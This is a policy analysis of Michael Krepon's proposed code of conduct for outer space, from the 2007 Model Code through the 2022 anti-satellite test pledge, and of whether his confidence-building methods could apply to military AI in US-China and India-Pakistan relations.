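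Krepon modeled the code on rules that already governed encounters between rival forces. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules to keep American and Soviet captains from playing games of chicken, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities did the same for forces on the ground and in the air. Neither agreement reduced anyone's forces. American presidents could conclude both as executive agreements, without a Senate vote, and more than thirty other navies later signed agreements like the one on incidents at sea. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Washington restrained its own captains only after Moscow had signed these agreements, while Krepon later advised governments to adopt a space code without waiting for their rivals.

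### The Model Code of 2007

Krepon and Heller's strict 2004 draft would have barred states from testing or deploying anti-satellite weapons, simulating attacks on satellites, or using lasers to impair them. It would also have required states to give 100 hours' notice before steering a spacecraft close to someone else's.

Three years later, Stimson released a much looser version, the *Model code of conduct for responsible spacefaring nations* (2007). Experts from non-governmental organisations in Canada, France, Japan, Russia and the United States completed it that October. They included Setsuko Aoki of Keio University in Japan, Alexei Arbatov of the Carnegie Moscow Center and Laurence Nardon of the French Institute of International Relations. All the experts took part in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their institutions or governments to the code. A later Stimson Center page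 adds China to the list of partners, but the 2007 text names no Chinese participant.

The Stimson Center text lists five rights and nine responsibilities. States have a right to operate in space without interference, including for military support, and they keep the right of self-defence. In return, they must refrain from "harmful interference against space objects", which the code does not define. They must also follow established guidelines for limiting debris, and develop and obey space traffic rules to prevent satellite collisions. They must share information relevant to safe operations, including information on tracking objects in orbit. A state worried about another's activities can ask for consultations, and the members would set up procedures for settling questions about compliance.

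In a 2007 test, China destroyed one of its own satellites, which the 2004 draft would plainly have forbidden. The experts had left that prohibition out of the Model Code. Under the Code, a critic would have to rely mainly on the debris clause, because China had not struck anyone else's satellite.

A looser code was easier to endorse. General Kevin Chilton, the incoming head of US Strategic Command, supported a code in principle in September 2007, according to Krepon and Stolar in *Sputnik + 50 Years*. The Bush administration still objected that new rules would limit American freedom of action. Krepon (2007) answered in *Will the Bush Administration Endorse a Space Code of Conduct?* that the same reasoning would rule out the Geneva Conventions and the codes American forces already followed.

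### The Russian–Chinese alternative

In February 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty on preventing the placement of weapons in outer space (PPWT). It focused on hardware, unlike the Model Code, which focused on behaviour.

| | Model Code (2007) | Russian–Chinese draft treaty (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Interference, debris, traffic and information sharing | Weapons placed in space; threat or use of force against space objects |
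| Main gaps | No explicit ban on weapons or tests | Debris, traffic and ground-based ASAT weapons |
| Legal force | Political commitment | Binding treaty |
| Verification | None built in; consultation about concerns | None |

Krepon was scathing about a revised version of the treaty in 2014. In remarks that SpaceNews published, he called it "a dodge" by two governments with active ASAT programmes, one of which, China, had the busiest unacknowledged testing programme in the world. The treaty would not have covered the kind of missile China fired in 2007. His own code had no verification clause either, but some breaches of it would be much easier to see, because tracking stations can count the pieces of a shattered satellite but cannot easily tell what an intact one is for.

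### Europe takes over

Stimson says it first proposed a code in 2002. Krepon later wrote in *Why we need a code of conduct for outer space* that Stimson had conceived the international code and the European Union had drafted it in detail. The record partly supports this. Portugal, which then held the EU presidency, asked Washington for comments on a European draft on 9 October 2007, according to a diplomatic document published by Scoop. Stimson did not release its Model Code until 24 October, so the published version cannot have been the source of the European draft.

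Krepon and Heller's 2004 essay may have influenced the Portuguese paper. The phrases "safer traffic management practices" and "more stringent space debris mitigation measures" appear word for word in both the essay and a US cable summarising the paper, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The American diplomat who wrote the cable may have chosen the wording, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The EU also had its own reasons to act. Farnsworth's *No End in Sight for Space Code* describes the EU proposal as a response to several UN resolutions asking for ideas on transparency in space. Stimson seems to deserve credit for publicising the idea early and probably for some of its language, but not for the European decision to pursue it.

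The EU presented its first full draft of the code in December 2008 and revised it several times. The central rule was that states should not damage or destroy space objects, except for safety, to reduce debris or in self-defence. The September 2013 version added warnings of predicted collisions, voluntary visits to launch sites and a yearly meeting. Rebstock, then an intern at Stimson, judged it stronger than the previous draft.

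The United States joined the effort in January 2012. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, it ruled out any code that "in any way constrains our national security-related activities in space". It could therefore support the effort without limiting those activities, and other governments had reason to wonder what the code would restrain.

### New York, July 2015

The EU planned a week of formal negotiations at the United Nations from 27 to 31 July 2015. Delegations from 109 states came, but they changed the programme at the start and spent the week in what the chair called "a non-negotiating mode". The official summary, *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (Marchisio, 2015), records that participants saw value in a voluntary code but disagreed about self-defence and about where to negotiate. Many insisted on a UN mandate and on consensus.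 The chair concluded that the most widely supported way forward was to seek a mandate from the General Assembly. The delegations neither negotiated the wording of the European text nor voted on it.

Krepon gave an angrier account in *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), accusing Russia and China of organising the opposition with help from Brazil, India, South Africa and the Non-Aligned Movement. They wanted the code to cover only peaceful uses of space, which would have excluded the military programmes that made a code necessary. They also argued that affirming a right of self-defence would open the way to weapons in orbit, although the UN Charter already contains that right.

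In January 2016 Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, called the negotiations "unsuccessful". According to Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016), she attributed this to a lack of agreement about basic terms such as "space weapon" and "peaceful use". Krepon had chosen a code partly to avoid having to define a space weapon, but governments still faced that problem when they had to decide which activities the code would cover.

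### The objections and Krepon's replies

The Indian analyst Ajey Lele doubted that a voluntary code would affect the states that mattered. In *Decoding the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, Lele (2012) pointed out that most signatories of the Hague Code of Conduct, a similar arrangement for ballistic missiles, had no such missiles. He thought a weak space code would give the world a false sense of security and take the pressure off governments to negotiate something stronger.

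Krepon replied in the same book that Lele was asking for penalties that no treaty provides. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has none for violators, and neither do the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. India would never let other countries punish it. He argued that rules still matter because without them nobody can call a state a rule-breaker or gather support for sanctions. This deals well with the complaint about enforcement, but it does not answer the example of the Hague code, because a norm does little if the only states that accept it have nothing to give up.

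American critics feared that the United States would obey the code while China ignored it. Krepon compared this objection to calling for an end to speed limits because some drivers speed. He added that the United States had more ways to retaliate than any other space power, and that states that obeyed the code could take countermeasures if others undermined it. So the code was reasonably safe to sign. But on this account the threat of retaliation, more than the code, restrains a determined violator, and the code mainly helps other governments agree that there has been a violation.

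Krepon wrote that critics were "exactly right" to say the EU had not included enough countries in the drafting. The EU had been trying to avoid the Conference on Disarmament, where the need for consensus had held up a treaty on nuclear bomb material for almost two decades. The EU later held seminars in Kuala Lumpur, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Astana, but these began four years after it presented its first full draft. Paul Meyer, a specialist in space diplomacy at Simon Fraser University, thought the process had by then alienated several influential space powers.

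### Signing without Russia and China

In 2012 Krepon wrote that a code would fall short unless the United States, Russia and China all joined. Two years later he advised supporters to hold a signing ceremony that autumn without waiting for what he called stragglers. He reconciled the two positions by betting that Moscow and Beijing would follow. China had joined the Outer Space Treaty 16 years late, and it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1980, 17 years after the superpowers. After the New York meeting he suggested that supporters set up an informal body and start applying the European draft, while letting other countries join later.

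He expected Russia and China to join "after meeting minimum military requirements" and after some embarrassment at being left out. This concedes a good deal to Lele. If a rival signs only after finishing the tests it needs, the norm may prevent later tests but has not stopped the rival from getting the weapon.

The EU held no signing ceremony, but in April 2022 the United States did something close to what Krepon had advised, on a much smaller scale. It pledged not to conduct destructive direct-ascent ASAT missile tests, in which a missile fired from Earth breaks up an object in orbit. The Secure World Foundation says Russia largely prompted the pledge by destroying a satellite in November 2021, which created more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. The pledge therefore supports Krepon's approach more than it suggests that he influenced the decision.

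The pledge does not require a definition of a space weapon, because anyone with a tracking network can see when a missile has shattered a satellite. It also gave Washington a proposal of its own. Washington had spent years opposing the Russian–Chinese treaty without offering an alternative, as Victoria Samson and Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation explain in *Shifting Out of Neutral*, an essay for the Stimson Center's website. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to nine with nine abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

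Far fewer governments have made the pledge than voted for it. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) counted 37 states in October 2023. The total was 38 in January 2025, and the European Union's *Conference on Disarmament* (2026) gave the same figure in August 2026. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States has promised to stop.

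Russia's 2021 test appears to be the latest destructive one, but the few years since are little evidence that the pledge works. No country destroyed a satellite with a missile between the American shot of 2008 and India's test in 2019, even though there was no pledge then. China kept testing during that period with weapons designed to miss, as Krepon noted in 2016, and the pledge would allow such tests. It also leaves states free to develop destructive ASAT weapons and to use them in war.

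The United States gave up little, since it had not run a destructive anti-satellite test since 2008. The Secure World Foundation considers such weapons of limited military use because the debris endangers everyone, including the attacker. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 commentary, suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it would lose little it values. Voluntary rules in space have followed much the same pattern. Krepon's bet that the stragglers would eventually join has not failed yet, since his own precedents suggest China could take until the late 2030s, but four years have brought no sign of movement.

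### Space weapons in 2026

The American pledge still stands, but Congress has never written it into law and any administration can drop it. In July 2026 the United States told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space. None of them mentioned the pledge, according to the Lowy Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) reports that at UN talks that month some states wanted to make a test ban legally binding, while others thought it too narrow. Missile defence complicates any ban, because an interceptor built to stop a missile can usually be used against a satellite.

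Meanwhile, the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". This was the country's first acknowledgement that it has deployed weapons in space, though Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes that he did not say what kind. On 5 December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had used a weapon from space for the first time and tried to hide it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) describes it as a test of a space-based weapon for missile defence.

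China had spent 18 years promoting a treaty against placing weapons in space, so Paparo's report, if accurate, strengthens Krepon's suspicion that the proposal was a dodge. The American announcement partly supports the treaty's defenders, who had always said that weapons in orbit were the main danger. Krepon and Heller's 2004 draft would have prohibited both countries' weapons, but it is unclear whether the Model Code would have prohibited either.

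## What Stimson's work on military AI takes from these ideas

No known Stimson paper on AI, cyber operations or autonomous weapons cites Krepon or credits his methods. The closest thing to a documented link is the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Disruption* (2025), a statement seeking support for a research initiative that "builds on the legacy" of Krepon and Blechman. The initiative covers AI alongside regional crises, proliferation and new reactor designs. *Nuclear Disruption* says that confidence-building measures "fail to account for new forms of instability", but it does not name any of Krepon's ideas that Stimson intends to apply to AI.

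Krepon's ideas and Stimson's work on military AI are therefore linked by a shared institution, methods and vocabulary. Stimson still brings together experts from rival countries, trains younger analysts and offers governments a choice of small steps, as Krepon did. The free online teaching he planned continues as Stimson's *Strategic Learning* project, which added expert interviews on cyber threats, drone warfare and air defence in 2025 and 2026.

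The vocabulary is weaker evidence, because people throughout the field talk about hotlines and codes of conduct. *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment* (Moodie and Zhang, 2022), a policy brief from a network Stimson helps run, warns that AI in a chain of command could start a war by mistake. It takes its definition of arms control from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Krepon adapted his measures from Cold War practice, so a Stimson proposal on AI can resemble them without deriving from them.

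### The 2019 workshop

Stimson took up military AI while Krepon was still alive. In August 2019 it held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York with the UN's disarmament office and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation. The workshop, which Switzerland funded, brought together experts from governments, companies, universities and research institutes. The organisers commissioned discussion papers from American, Russian and Chinese authors. Stimson had also gathered experts from several countries to write its Model Code for space, but it gave technology companies a larger role in the workshop because they were developing much of the AI.

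Melanie Sisson, then a nonresident fellow at Stimson, wrote the summary in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Participants worried about both autonomous weapons and software that only advises. A commander who fears that the enemy will decide faster has a reason to act on a machine's recommendation without checking it. People using such systems also tend to dismiss information that contradicts the machine's advice. In combat, events could move faster than anyone can follow.

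Opacity makes this worse. If nobody can tell why a system produced an answer, an error caused by a design fault or by an enemy tampering with the data can go unnoticed. Participants disagreed about whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt nuclear early warning systems, but they noted that linking several AI systems together would make a malfunction in command and control harder to find.

Participants also expected an arms race to waste money, frighten rivals and push armed forces to field systems they had not tested properly. By the workshop's account, governments have an incentive to hide their progress on AI, so a rival may not see their forces clearly, whereas each side in the nuclear rivalry Krepon described could see the other's.

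The participants broadly agreed that reducing these risks would take industry self-regulation, transparency and confidence-building measures, and agreements between governments. They suggested common test procedures, more openness about new military capabilities and a place for companies on the committees that review weapons. They did not draft rules for any particular pair of rivals. Even "autonomy" had no settled meaning, a problem that the talks on outer space had also had with "space weapon."

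### Stimson's recent work

Much of Stimson's newer work on AI concerns civilian uses. Its list of publications on emerging technology includes pieces on a feminist approach to AI in sub-Saharan Africa, inclusive AI in India, and a July 2025 summit about AI for social good. The security papers on the list are mainly about cyber operations. Research for this report found no Stimson paper from 2025 or 2026 devoted to military AI.

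Stimson's cyber programme borrows from older fields, as Krepon did. Its accountability project studies how governments have handled other international threats, looking for lessons that apply to hacking. In December 2022 remarks listed on its *Cyber Accountability* page, Stimson urged UN negotiators to consider models that states had already agreed elsewhere, including points of contact. These are named officials whom another government can reach when something goes wrong, an arrangement similar to a hotline but more modest.

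The programme has since put more weight on deterrence. The Stimson Center's 2025 report *Beyond Denial* argues that states can deter cyberattacks and treats accountability as part of deterrence. The Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* describes a workshop at Geneva Cyber Week in 2026 on how identifying attackers could help enforce agreed norms. Krepon's case for rules without penalties depended on governments being able to identify the rule-breaker, but a hacker can route an attack through a third country, so governments may not agree on which state is responsible.

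### Proposals for India and Pakistan

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan raised this problem in South Asia. *India-Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution*, an October 2025 commentary, carries the byline of Allison Pytlak, who directs Stimson's cyber programme, although Stimson's publication list credits it to Kashoon Leeza. It reports that Pakistani media credited their military with disrupting an Indian communications network, affecting power lines and government websites, and that hackers sympathetic to India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority. The commentary says the crisis showed both cyber operations and AI entering combat in the region, but all its details concern hacking. It does not establish whether AI chose targets, steered drones or helped intercept missiles, so it is weak evidence for claims about AI's role in the fighting.

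The commentary recommends a cyber hotline, published standards of evidence for blaming an attacker, and a commitment not to pass hacking tools to non-state groups. One of its examples shows why a hotline alone would not be enough. The Russian-linked group Turla reportedly broke into the systems of a Pakistan-based group to spy on Indian networks, which made Pakistan look responsible. A Pakistani official who answered a call about that operation could have truthfully denied involvement but would have had no way to convince India.

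Haleema Saadia, writing in South Asian Voices in September 2025, proposed extending the 1988 India-Pakistan agreement against attacking nuclear facilities to cover cyberattacks on those facilities and on nuclear command systems. This is close to Krepon's method of building on what the two countries already accept. They carry out the existing agreement by exchanging lists of locations, but the new pledge would have to work without a list of the networks that carry nuclear orders, because the other side could use it to find where to break in. Saadia doubts that either government would want to risk a nuclear strike by attacking these systems. If she is right, both could promise restraint without giving up much.

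A 2024 article in South Asian Voices applies the older arms control tools to AI. It starts with India's deployment of 140 AI-based surveillance systems along the border with Pakistan in October 2023. AI that sifts images and sensor data might find the trucks and trains that carry nuclear missiles. Pakistan, which is smaller and has less room to hide them, might then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. The article proposes a code of conduct for military AI, unofficial Track II talks and dedicated communication channels, but acknowledges that the two countries would struggle to define an AI incident or verify what they told each other in an emergency.

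Sahar Khan, deputy director of Stimson's South Asia programme from 2023 to 2025, made more specific proposals in March 2026, after leaving. Her commentary, *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, was published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of experts and former officials. She wants both governments to promise that humans will control any nuclear launch and to agree informally not to hack systems close to nuclear command. She also wants a special channel for drone incidents, since a hotline is useful only if people have time to work out whose aircraft they are looking at.

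Her most practical idea is a "pause-and-verify" rule. When an alert is ambiguous, an automated air defence system would need a second confirmation before it could engage a wider set of targets. Either country could adopt this without the other's agreement, and each gains from not shooting down the wrong aircraft. But a second confirmation takes time, and Pakistan had hardly any when a BrahMos flew towards one of its air bases in May 2025. Commanders might accept a pause for a slow drone near the border but refuse one for a missile like that.

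Both writers speak for themselves, and neither Stimson nor APLN has adopted their proposals. The overlap with Krepon is again in method. Khan says her measures require no deep trust, only recognition that both countries are vulnerable, which is almost exactly the bargain Krepon described in 1998.

### From a missile test to a software update

Proposals like these usually leave out what a notice about AI would include. Notice of a ballistic missile test is useful because the other side can use radar to check whether the missile flew as announced.

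Suppose India installs software that helps its air defence crews decide which radar tracks are hostile. India could tell Pakistan when the system enters service, which bases will use it, what kinds of target it covers and whether a person must approve each shot. Pakistan might see the launchers from a satellite and pick up the radar signals, but it could not check whether a person approves each shot, because a battery that fires on an officer's order looks the same from across the border as one that fires by itself.

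A month later India updates the software. The launchers have not moved and the radar signals are unchanged, but the system may now classify an aircraft as hostile on less evidence, or may no longer wait for an officer's approval. Unlike a new missile, which normally needs test flights that a neighbour can watch, a software update can be tested entirely indoors.

India could announce every update, but this would overwhelm Pakistan with notices about minor repairs and tell it when the system had faults. A better rule would be to announce only changes that affect who approves a shot or what the system may fire at, but India would decide which changes qualified, and Pakistan would have to take its word. Pakistan could ask for test results, but these might reveal which aircraft the system fails to recognise. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman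 on this general obstacle to arms control. The openness that shows one side is complying can also expose weaknesses the other could exploit.

Advance notice works much better for something that moves. India could announce the dates, place and number of aircraft in a trial of autonomous drones and promise to keep them a fixed distance from the border. Pakistan could check nearly all of this by radar and would be more likely to see a stray drone as an accident. CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, proposed both notifications and information-sharing about AI-enabled systems. Giving notice of a drone trial is easier than sharing information, but it resembles the existing rules on exercises and reveals little about the AI.

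A hotline needs fewer changes because it does not depend on inspections. An officer can use it to say that a drone crossed the border by mistake, but the caller has to know what happened. In the BrahMos accident of 2022, India knew that it had fired the missile. With an opaque system, the army responsible might not know for hours whether the cause was a fault, a hack or an order. An early call could then say only that the flight was unintended and that the operators were grounding the other drones. The neighbour could check whether those drones had stopped flying. Standing orders to call before the investigation is finished would matter more than a new telephone line.

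The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, already in draft, came out of two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. Krepon's experience with space suggests judging any such code by what outsiders can see. Radar can record an armed drone crossing a boundary in peacetime, so outsiders could check a rule against such crossings, whereas a rule that a human must approve every strike concerns what happens inside the software and the chain of command. The drone rule resembles the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, but a state whose drone broke it could still blame a malfunction. The code would therefore have to make governments answer for what their systems do, whether or not anyone intended it.

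### Do rivals want these measures?

The best argument for applying Krepon's methods to AI is that they require little of governments. Two states competing over AI can still want to avoid a conflict caused by a faulty sensor. China said in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, and American officials have voiced similar fears. The two countries can use a hotline without signing a treaty or getting one through the US Senate.

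In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is good evidence that the two rivals can state a norm about military AI without a treaty, but also that they do it slowly. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says the agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", even though governments find it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own. The statement has no means of verification. It also doesn't address the more likely danger that a president orders a strike after an AI system raises a false alarm, because a human would still control the decision.

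The two governments went a little further in September 2026. Before Xi's visit to the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI-related security incidents. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In its own account, China referred to continuing dialogue and jointly preventing misuse, and affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

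Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and nobody will enforce or verify them. Krepon used "arms control" loosely enough to include them. Washington and Beijing could agree to talk because talking did not require them to slow down. Trump said the same month that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology.

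Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overstate the technical obstacles. Although AI changes quickly, armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. Much of the technology also comes from private companies. Their standards and testing methods are partly public, so an agreement can mention them more easily than it can a secret weapons programme.

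This is a fair answer to the claim that any agreement would be out of date by the time it was signed. It deals less well with updates, because an army can take years to adopt a system and then change how it behaves overnight. Public standards are useful for agreeing on terms and tests, but they do not show how an army changed a commercial model after buying it.

Private companies also complicate the incident channel. Krepon's hotlines connected governments whose own forces had caused the alarm. If a commercial model behaves unexpectedly inside a military system, engineers at the company that built it may be the first to understand why. US officials could have a direct line to Beijing but nothing useful to report until those engineers contacted the Pentagon.
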